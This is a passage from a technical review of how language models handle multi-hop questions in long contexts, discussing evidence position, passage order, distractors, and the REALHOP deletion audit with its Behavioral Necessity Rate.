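On NeoQA, wrong pointers did no harm and sometimes helped slightly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the questions are structured. In MuSiQue, a model has to find the linking entity before it can look up the answer, so missing one passage breaks the chain. Many NeoQA questions need separate facts, such as two dates, that a model can find in any order. But one of their NeoQA examples is a chain, in which one article identifies a speaker and another reports what she said about a security audit. Zhang and colleagues also note that NeoQA gives the model a list of possible answers, which may help it find the evidence regardless of the pointer.

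The NeoQA scores are another reason to doubt the probe. With the evidence in the end block, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.18% without a pointer, 54.98% with a correct one and 55.77% with a wrong one. Since a wrong pointer also raised the score, the gain can't come from knowing where the evidence is.

### Whether distance matters

Earlier studies had found that accuracy falls as supporting passages move apart. Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, placed the supporting passages at chosen positions among 20 passages, either adjacent or separated. Scores were generally higher when the supporting passages were adjacent, and the team concluded that the distance between them matters as well as their position.

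However, two of their five adjacent arrangements put all the evidence at an edge of the context, and none of the separated ones did. A fairer comparison is between each separated pair and the adjacent pairs at its two positions, as in the next table for GPT-3.5 on two-hop MuSiQue questions. An answer counts as right if it contains the reference answer.

| Separated pair | Accuracy (%) | Adjacent pairs at the same places | Average of the adjacent pairs |
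|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 53.8 | 56.2 and 43.5 | 49.8 |
| 5 and 10 | 40.9 | 43.5 and 41.2 | 42.3 |
| 10 and 15 | 38.2 | 41.2 and 43.9 | 42.6 |
| 15 and 20 | 45.2 | 43.9 and 52.7 | 48.3 |

Separating the pair lowers accuracy by 1.2 points on average, while moving an adjacent pair changes it by 15. Accuracy was nearly as high with the pair at positions 1 and 5 as at 1 and 2, so the first position seems to have helped GPT-3.5 as it helped the models on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step raised its scores in the middle positions but left a gap of about 14 points between the best and worst positions.

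Distance, as well as position, seems to affect scores in Baker and colleagues' data. On HotpotQA, MPT-7B, another model they tested, scored 2 to 7 points lower on every separated pair than on either of the adjacent pairs at the same places.

Distance also matters when there are more facts to collect. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, spread about ten relevant items through 32,000 tokens. On tasks such as finding matching rows in a large table, accuracy fell sharply when the items first moved apart, then more slowly as the distance grew. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 models greatly reduced the loss of accuracy for evidence in the middle but barely changed the effect of spacing. The table rows don't depend on one another, so the difficulty is still in finding them, which has to be done one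 by one when they are scattered. Zhang and colleagues never had more than four supporting passages, and their contexts were much shorter, so the two results are compatible.

### Order and the causal mask

Most current language models have a causal mask, a rule that lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Models generate text one token at a time, so the mask keeps them from using the words they are learning to predict during training. But it also applies to the passages in the prompt.

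If the Highway Pursuit passage comes before the Spy Hunter passage, the model can't use the statement that Bally Midway developed Spy Hunter while it processes the Highway Pursuit passage. It can still connect the two afterward, since the tokens of the second passage and of the answer can attend to both. If the Spy Hunter passage comes first, the model already has the linking entity when it reaches the passage with the answer.

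Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, tested whether the order of the supporting passages matters on MuSiQue's development set. They compared the order of the hops, its reverse, and the dataset's original order. The scores of eight Qwen and Llama models, used as released, changed by about two points at most, in no consistent direction. After training on MuSiQue, all eight did best with the passages in the order of the hops, scoring 1.0 to 3.7 points higher than with the original order, and worst with the reverse order, scoring 1.4 to 4.3 points lower.

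They then changed the mask so that all the tokens in the context could attend to one another, and retrained the models. Accuracy was 0.5 to 7.8 points higher than with ordinary training. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, went from 58.05% to 62.96%. The order of the passages also generally mattered less. The original mask therefore seems to limit accuracy on multi-hop questions.

The effect of passage order is weaker evidence for this than the gain from changing the mask. Flan-T5, a Google model family, processes its input without a causal mask, so order should matter little. Yet four of its five sizes scored about two points higher with the passages in hop order and about two points lower with them reversed. Huang and colleagues suggest that this comes from Flan-T5's training data.

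They also tested distance by inserting up to five distractors between neighbouring supporting passages. The accuracy of untrained models fell as the gaps grew. But the last supporting passage always stayed at the end of the context, so each added distractor pushed the other supporting passages towards the middle, and the fall could come from their position rather than the distance between them.

A deletion test suggests that order and distance make so little difference on longer questions because the model doesn't need every passage. Huang and colleagues removed the passage for the first hop and split the questions by whether Qwen2.5-7B could answer that hop from memory. Where it couldn't, the trained model fell from 63.9% to 36.2% on two-hop questions but went from 56.2% to 57.2% on four-hop questions.

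### Combining facts that are easy to find

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing combination alone. It stated the facts of a chain in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. Several large open models were tested with written reasoning switched off, so each had to answer at once. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of three-hop questions. Kimi's accuracy then fell to 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six, while DeepSeek and Nemotron were no better than chance by six hops.

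So these models can easily combine two plainly stated facts, which fits the view that two-hop errors in long contexts come largely from failing to find the facts. The same does not hold for longer chains. These models are also far larger than the 7- to 14-billion-parameter models Zhang and colleagues used, and one-line facts are easier to use than encyclopedia paragraphs.

Requiring a model to cite the lines it used is another way to separate finding facts from answering questions. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, count a response as fully correct only if both the answer and the cited lines are right. With two facts hidden among 10,000 characters of unrelated ones, every leading model they tested was fully correct at least 98% of the time, so question difficulty can't explain the failures in longer contexts. In another test, where the second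 fact only restated common knowledge, models often cited incomplete evidence, perhaps because they supplied the missing fact from memory.

### Reasoning models in noisy contexts

Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, scored as well with 16 distractors as with the supporting passages alone. They suggest that distractors may prompt a reasoning model to check its work more carefully. Reasoning made the model's output on NeoQA about six times as long.

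The match doesn't seem to hold on MuSiQue. According to an appendix, the reasoning version also lost accuracy there when distractors were present. The pointer also raised its score by up to 5.26 points, so the model was still missing evidence it could have used. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the model checked itself more often with distractors than without.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) measured this and found the opposite. When the prompt included a long irrelevant text, models working on competition mathematics wrote shorter reasoning and started fewer checks. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of their reasoning narrowed the accuracy gap, though the extra checking worked better without the irrelevant text. Lee and colleagues' NoisyBench tests also count against Zhang and colleagues' finding, since they showed large losses with added text that resembled the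 question.

Differences in the distractors could account for much of this disagreement. In NoisyBench, random documents did much less harm to most models. Zhang and colleagues used the benchmarks' own distractors, which are harder than random text but were not written to mislead a model about a particular question. The tasks also differ. A model answering from passages has to decide which to trust, and it can compare them in its written reasoning, whereas the text added to a mathematics problem is irrelevant and can only distract the model. The choice of model may also matter, because Zhang and colleagues tested a single reasoning model with 8 billion parameters.

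Position itself may matter much less for newer models. Li and colleagues placed one supporting passage at five positions among 20 and found that GPT-5.2's accuracy on English questions varied by 2.1 points and DeepSeek-V4's by 2.7, both without extended reasoning. The variation was larger in some other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Switching on reasoning made the DeepSeek models' accuracy vary even less with position.

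Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting passages in 38.4% of them and missed the most relevant passage in 27.7%. The rest had no clear cause. The study used single-hop questions and random distractors, so its results don't show what happens when a strong model needs two passages in different places. Zhang and colleagues tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, so it remains open whether the weakest-link effect also occurs in models like DeepSeek-V3.2.

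## Deleting each hop in turn in the REALHOP audit

Deleting the evidence for each hop in turn tests whether a model needs it to answer correctly, whereas moving a passage can show only how easily the model finds it. Tao and colleagues at Tencent and Peking University ran this deletion test on five existing benchmarks. They then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with replaced names and added false chains, and deleted the hops again. They also masked parts of long documents, so REALHOP includes removing, masking, replacing and adding context.

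### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

Their measure, the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR), starts from the questions that a model answers correctly with the full context. For each of them, the experimenters delete the evidence for one hop, ask again, restore the evidence, and go on to the next hop. Let Hᵢ be the set of hops in question i, and let Dᵢₕ be 1 if the model still answers correctly without the evidence for hop h and 0 if it doesn't. Then

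BNR = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/|Hᵢ|) Σₕ (1 − Dᵢₕ)

where n is the number of questions answered correctly with the full context, and the first sum runs over those questions only.

Suppose a model answers a two-hop question and a four-hop question correctly. Deleting either hop of the two-hop question makes the answer wrong, so that question scores 1. Only one of the four deletions makes the answer to the four-hop question wrong, so it scores 0.25. The BNR is the average of the two scores, 62.5%. Pooling the six deletions would give 50%, because the four-hop question would count twice as much as the two-hop one. Questions the model gets wrong with the full context are excluded.

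BNR counts every failure after a deletion the same way, so two models could both have a BNR of 90%, one because it declines to answer when a hop is missing and the other because it makes up an answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026), which compares models' answers on matched pairs of sufficient and insufficient contexts, counts declining as the right response when the evidence is incomplete.

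### Five existing benchmarks

The table gives averages over DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. BNR and accuracy with the full context are in per cent, and the last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after each kind of deletion. The last two rows are for FalseCoTQA and the questions to which Bhuiya and colleagues added linked passages with changed names, two benchmarks with false chains already in the context.

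| Benchmark | BNR | Accuracy, full context | Change, one hop deleted | Change, control deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | −22.0 | −0.1 |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | −11.5 | +0.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | −14.1 | +0.5 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | −27.5 | −3.9 |
| Bhuiya and colleagues' questions | 48.9 | 87.8 | −43.0 | −1.4 |

Accuracy after deletion and BNR cover different questions. The 65.4% accuracy on MuSiQue after a deletion is an average over all 790 questions, including the eighth or so that the models got wrong with the full context. BNR leaves those out, because we can't learn which evidence a model needs from a question it gets wrong with all the evidence. Accuracy would have fallen to about 63.5% if no wrong answers had become right after a deletion. Because some did, the drop in accuracy slightly understates how many right answers the deletions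 spoiled.

BNR does not subtract the effect of deleting unneeded text. This makes little difference in most rows, where accuracy barely moved after the control deletion. On FalseCoTQA, accuracy fell by 3.9 points on average and by 7.2 for DeepSeek, so part of that benchmark's BNR probably comes from answers that any deletion could have changed.

The last row approximates deleting the Spy Hunter passage while keeping the false chain about Road Blaster. Current models still answered correctly after about half of such deletions. Some of those answers must come from memory, but a model could also reach "Adam Dawes" by elimination. The Road Blaster passage names Atari as the developer, which rules out the false chain and leaves Dawes as the only other person who remade a game.

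Tao and colleagues didn't test the models on the questions alone, so the audit can't show how much the models remembered. Other studies disagree about how well models can answer from memory. *Hi-Q* (2026), a paper on search methods, gave GPT-4o mini only the questions and got 29.4% EM on HotpotQA, 23.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 13.1% on MuSiQue. GPT-5 reached 25.0% on MuSiQue. Zhang and colleagues found accuracy near zero on MuSiQue without documents, but most of their models replied "Unanswerable", which doesn't show that they knew nothing.

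These scores are probably a lower limit on how much memory helps after a single deletion, since a model that can't recall a whole chain may still recall one fact in it. Tao and colleagues asked only for the answer and didn't mention declining in their prompt. This gave a model that would otherwise have pointed out the gap some reason to guess, and each lucky guess lowers the BNR.

### How REALHOP rebuilds a question

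The paper illustrates the method with a chain about a manuscript. The question asks, in effect, which museum displays the manuscript that a certain man's son wrote. Language models do most of the rewriting, in five steps:

1. **New names.** Invented names replace the real ones in the question, the answer and the facts of the chain. Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, *River Notes* becomes *Winter Letters*, and North Museum becomes Harbor Museum. The original passages stay in the context under their old names, as background.
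2. **Split relations.** For at least half of the hops, always including the last, two or more premises replace the direct statement. One sentence lists *Winter Letters* under entry E7 of an exhibition catalogue, and another gives Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7. Neither is enough alone.
3. **Competing paths.** Each hop gets at least one complete path to a wrong answer. Evan's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which Harbor Museum displays, but Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which West Museum displays. A model now has to use the word "son" to choose between the museums.
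4. **Placement.** The new sentences go into existing passages. The true facts go where the original evidence was, and the competing facts go into other suitable passages. A record of the exact position of each fact allows the experimenters to delete it later.
5. **Checks.** Automated checks look for missing facts and damage to the original text. A second review looks for ambiguous references and unintended correct answers. It removes faulty competing paths, and a question goes out if too few paths remain.

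The competing paths are either Strict or Flexible. A Strict path differs from the true chain only at the hop it targets. If the target is authorship, Evan's son might have translated another manuscript rather than written it, and a museum displays that manuscript. A Flexible path may differ at a later hop instead. For example, he might have written another manuscript that the museum stores but doesn't display.

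The checks never use the models' answers before and after deletion to decide which questions to keep, so a high BNR on REALHOP can't come from discarding questions that models answered despite a deletion. WebDetective, by contrast, kept only questions that a test model failed whenever a piece of evidence was missing. Two people also checked 100 of the finished MuSiQue questions, with a third settling disagreements, and accepted 98. In the two rejected questions, a pronoun referred to the wrong person.

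### BNR before and after the rebuild

The average BNR on the 790 MuSiQue questions rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, and each of the three models ended between 93.9% and 95.0%. Accuracy with the full context fell from 86.1–88.7% to 68.5–83.5%, so the models still answered most of the questions correctly.

The rebuilt questions are harder, so the rise could have come from a change in which questions the models answered correctly. Tao and colleagues recalculated both figures using only the questions each model got right in both versions, 482 to 599 per model. The rise was almost the same, at 66.6 to 69.7 points.

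The deletion itself is a second possible cause, because losing any text from the rebuilt context might make a model answer wrongly. There is a little evidence of this. Between 89.7% and 93.0% of the right answers stayed right after a control deletion on the rebuilt questions, compared with 96.6% to 97.8% on the originals. But only about 6% stayed right after the deletion of a hop, so this effect can account for at most a small part of the 94.4%.

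With the full context, 64% to 70% of the models' wrong answers to the rebuilt questions exactly matched the end of a planned competing path. The added paths therefore caused most of these errors, whether or not the models also skipped a hop.

### What the ablation says about memory and shortcuts

To find out which changes mattered, Tao and colleagues tested the parts of the construction separately on 73 questions (the 80-question sample minus seven items with a faulty question or answer key). Accuracy is measured with the full context, and all figures are percentages.

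| Version | Accuracy, six earlier models | Accuracy, three current models | BNR, current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Rewritten evidence only | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| Rewritten evidence, Flexible paths | 34.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| Rewritten evidence, Strict paths | 25.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Rewritten evidence, both kinds of path | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

Rewriting the evidence with invented names barely lowered the current models' accuracy but more than doubled their BNR. The models could answer the original questions without much of the evidence, but they depended on more of the text when the names were invented.

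The question lengths give a rough estimate of where the surviving answers came from. The sample has 39 two-hop, 23 three-hop and 11 four-hop questions. Suppose the answer appears only in the last hop's passage, and a model fails whenever that passage is deleted but never when an earlier one is. Its BNR would be 50% on two-hop questions, 33% on three-hop and 25% on four-hop, or 41% on average across the sample.

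The BNR on the original questions is 23.3%, well below 41%, so the models must sometimes have given the right answer after losing the passage that contained it. Even if they answered correctly after every deletion of an earlier hop, they would also have to do so after 43% of last-hop deletions to produce a BNR that low. They either remembered the answer, guessed it, or found it in another passage. Memory is the most likely explanation for most of these cases, since few MuSiQue answers are easy to guess.

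No model can remember the answer when the evidence has been rewritten, because the new answer is invented. Deleting the last hop should then always spoil the answer, which accounts for 41 of the 57.9 points. The other 17 points must come from deleting earlier hops, which make up the remaining 59% of deletions. So the models still answered correctly about 71% of the time after losing an earlier hop. They had no memory of Evan Hale, so they must have worked out the answer from the remaining text.

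The simplest such route is to take the only available ending. If the sentence about Evan's son is missing, but the context contains just one newly described manuscript in just one museum, that museum is the obvious answer. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model can do this without following the chain. Three base models, not trained to follow instructions, were given pairs of premises such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the father of C" and asked for A's grandchild. They answered correctly when the prompt held one chain, but when it held two, they guessed between the two endings.

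Guo and colleagues then trained a three-layer transformer on the same kind of puzzle, using symbols instead of people. Early in training, it learned to tell the end of a chain from its middle, because a linking entity appears in two premises and an end appears in only one. At that stage it answered by picking an end at random. After about 800 training steps, it abruptly learned to look up the linking entity first and use it to find the end, and its accuracy reached 100%. Both methods give the right answer when the context contains a single chain, so a competing chain is needed to tell them apart.

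Adding either kind of competing path to the rewritten evidence raised the BNR by another 27 to 29 points. With both kinds, the BNR reached 91.3%, and by the same estimate the models still answered correctly after only about 15% of the deletions of earlier hops. Guessing at random among the endings would do better on two-hop questions if the true ending and both required competitors remained. So after a deletion the models often chose a competing path whose evidence was still complete, or declined to answer.

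Models therefore seem to use both memory and shortcuts in the text to answer when a hop is missing, and blocking only one of these isn't enough to prevent it. Real names with false chains gave a BNR of 48.9% on Bhuiya and colleagues' questions. Invented names without false chains gave 57.9%, and invented names with false chains gave more than 90%. The 48.9% comes from a different set of questions than the other two figures, so the comparison is only approximate.

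The ablation doesn't isolate how much each cause contributes. The rise from 23.3% to 57.9% isn't the effect of the renaming alone, because the rewriting also split relations into premises and added new sentences. The order of the steps also matters. Many answers could survive a deletion in either of two ways, through memory or because there was only one plausible ending. These answers stay right after the renaming, so the ablation counts them towards the competing paths. Adding the competing paths first would have made memory look more important. The ablation lacks a version of the same 73 questions with competing paths, real names and otherwise unchanged evidence.

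### Earlier and current models

The competing paths reduced the accuracy of earlier models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, much more than that of current models. The earlier models' average fell 46 points, from 65.5% on the original questions to 19.5% on the full rebuild, while the current models' average fell 12 points, from 94.9% to 82.8%. In both groups, the competing paths caused about 85% of the fall, and the rewriting caused the rest. GPT-4o fell from 71.2% to 16.4%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 93.2% to 89.0%.

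Gu and colleagues point out that failure on a test with only invented names is ambiguous, because the reasoning may be too hard or the model may lack the background it usually relies on. The ablation mostly resolves this ambiguity. Invented names lowered the current models' scores by about 2 points and the earlier models' by about 7, even with the relations split into premises. The earlier models' main difficulty was choosing between similar chains.

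Current models are good at choosing between chains, but they still don't depend on every passage when there is an easier way to the answer. Their BNR on the original questions was only 23.3%. Earlier models answered so few of the rebuilt questions correctly that Tao and colleagues did not calculate a BNR for them, so it is unknown whether they depended on the evidence more or less than current models do.

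### Long documents

Tao and colleagues also built 216 questions into the long documents of LongBench v2, with prompts of roughly 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. The chains in these questions are fictional from the start, and the original questions guide only the style of the new ones. The sentences for different hops are spread across the document.

The table shows results for seven of the 16 models, in per cent. The original and rebuilt questions used the same multiple-choice format, and the rebuilt version used the ends of competing paths as wrong options. The last column averages three runs in which the models had to write the answer themselves.

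| Model | Original, multiple choice | Rebuilt, multiple choice | Rebuilt, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4 | 94.4 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1 | 75.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.8 | 79.6 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.1 | 50.0 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.2 | 38.9 | 29.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.3 | 49.5 | 26.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 62.5 | 35.2 | 26.4 |

The gap between the best and worst of the 16 models grew from 13.9 points on the original questions to 59.2 on the rebuilt ones. With 216 questions, the best and worst scores of 16 equally good models could differ by up to about 11 points through luck alone, so the original benchmark hardly ranks these models. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first on the original questions and twelfth on the rebuilt questions with written answers.

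A wide spread in scores shows that a test separates models, but not necessarily by their ability to combine facts. A model could also do badly on the rebuilt questions because it fails to find a few sentences in a very long document or to reject near-miss facts. The rebuilt questions have different content from the originals and are not harder versions of them, and the two strongest Claude models in the table scored higher on them than on the originals when both sets were multiple choice.

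The BNR on the rebuilt long documents was between 96.5% and 98.1% for the three models Tao and colleagues audited. These figures rest on only 58 to 89 questions per model, because the models got most of the others wrong with the full document. A model that answers about a third of its questions correctly may have got some of them right by luck, and a lucky answer is likely to change after any deletion, whether or not the deletion removes evidence.

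### Masking a fifth of the document

Another test, by Tao and colleagues, needs no marked evidence. They removed a random continuous stretch covering 20% of the document and asked the question again, doing this with three different stretches per question. If a question depended on a single place in the document, each removal would delete that place 20% of the time, so the answer would survive all three removals in 0.8³, or 51.2%, of cases.

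On LongBench v2, between 75.3% and 81.7% of the right answers stayed right under all three masks. Many of the questions therefore have no single passage that a model must read, either because several passages hold the information or because the model doesn't need the document. Results were similar on two benchmarks of questions about books. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by 1.9 to 2.7 points on these two and LongBench v2. The same masks lowered accuracy by 17 to 22 points on Loong, a benchmark of questions about several documents, so some long-document tests are sensitive to missing text.

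The masks lowered accuracy on the 216 rebuilt questions by 11.4 to 23.8 points, compared with 1.4 to 2.3 points on the original questions about the same documents. The models lost 42% to 58% of their starting scores on the rebuilt questions, about what one would expect if every hop mattered. For example, if three pieces of evidence were far apart, masking a 20% stretch would remove one of them 60% of the time.

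This test can't show which hop was necessary, or that all of them were. Accuracy would fall on questions with one essential sentence and on questions with five, though at different rates. The test is useful as an easy first check on a benchmark without marked evidence, which the BNR requires.

### Single runs and judges

Most of the BNR figures come from one run with the full context and one run per deletion, but repeating the same run can change the answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran small models on mathematics questions under identical settings, always taking the most likely next token, and between 1.2% and 2.3% of outcomes changed. The judge that marks the answers adds some variation too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini changed its verdict in 2.8% of repeated trials at temperature zero, and GPT-4.1 mini did so in 7.9%.

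These changes push the BNR up. It starts from right answers, so a random change after a deletion can only make a right answer wrong, which looks like dependence on the deleted hop. Part of the 27.4% for MuSiQue is probably such noise, since a few right answers also changed after the control deletions. Noise of a few points can't explain the rise to 94.4%.

One of the experiments had three runs. It used FRAMES, a set of questions that need several Wikipedia articles. FRAMES doesn't mark its hops, so a language model inferred them, and Tao and colleagues rebuilt 81 of the questions in the same way as for MuSiQue. The BNR rose from 6.6–8.1% to 88.9–89.9%. Across the runs, Gemini's BNR on the rebuilt questions ranged from 87.8% to 91.1%. The three models differed by only about one point on the rebuilt MuSiQue questions, which is less than this variation, so the gap isn't evidence of a real difference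 between them.

The very low starting figures for FRAMES probably reflect the deletions more than the models. The experimenters removed a quoted sentence and other text that mentioned both ends of the same fact, but they kept the rest of each article, which could easily still point to the answer.

### Invented sentences in real passages

The rebuilt questions put sentences about invented people into passages on other subjects, and models may detect them. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how visible such editing can be. They broke the chain in 2,214 HotpotQA questions by changing the linking entity in the later passage. They then used a language model to score how probable each passage's wording was, without reference to the chain. This score ranked the intact version above the edited one in nearly every pair (0.997, where chance is 0.5). Systems meant to detect missing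 evidence scored between 0.732 and 0.998 on the same pairs, so even a near-perfect score didn't show that they had followed the chain.

In REALHOP, the version with only rewritten evidence is the most exposed to this problem, because every inserted sentence belongs to the true chain. A model that recognises the inserted sentences has found nearly everything it needs, which could explain some of the answers that survived the deletion of an earlier hop. The competing paths reduce the problem, since their sentences are also inserted but lead elsewhere. Han and colleagues' result comes from a different kind of edit, and Tao and colleagues did not test whether models can recognise their edits.

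The invented chains also limit how far the result applies outside the test. A person asking about real films or companies wants a model to use what it knows, and a model that fills a gap from memory isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. The BNR shows how much the text mattered under ordinary benchmark conditions when the questions are real, and how much it matters to a model with no other source of information when they are invented.

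### Dependence on evidence and the way a model reasons

A low BNR can understate how much a model depends on its context, because the audit deletes only one hop at a time. If both supporting passages contain the answer, a model may still answer correctly after either deletion but fail when both are gone, and BNR would count neither passage as necessary. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, found that, on multi-hop questions, deleting both supporting passages did far more harm than deleting either one.

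The deletions on the rebuilt MuSiQue questions are also less precise than the construction. They remove the whole supporting passage, including any competing sentences placed in it, which may leave the model with fewer wrong paths to choose from and would then lower the BNR. They also never remove only one premise of a split relation, so the 94.4% indicates that models need the passage for each hop, but not that they need both halves of each split relation.

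A more basic limit, which also applied to the DiRe probe, is that BNR measures what a model does when evidence is missing, and the model may work differently when nothing is missing. Tao and colleagues accept that a high BNR doesn't show whether a model used a hop internally. For the question about Evan Hale, one model might find his son, then the son's manuscript, then the museum. Another might start from the museums and reject each one whose manuscript has the wrong author. Both would fail without the sentence about the son, and both would get a BNR of 100%.

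Both of those methods at least connect the facts, but a model could get the same BNR just by being easy to mislead. With the sentence about the son gone, the only complete path left runs through the nephew. If a model takes that path, the result shows only that the missing sentence would have changed its choice. Finding out how the model made that choice would require tracing its internal computation, as Guo and colleagues did with their three-layer transformer.
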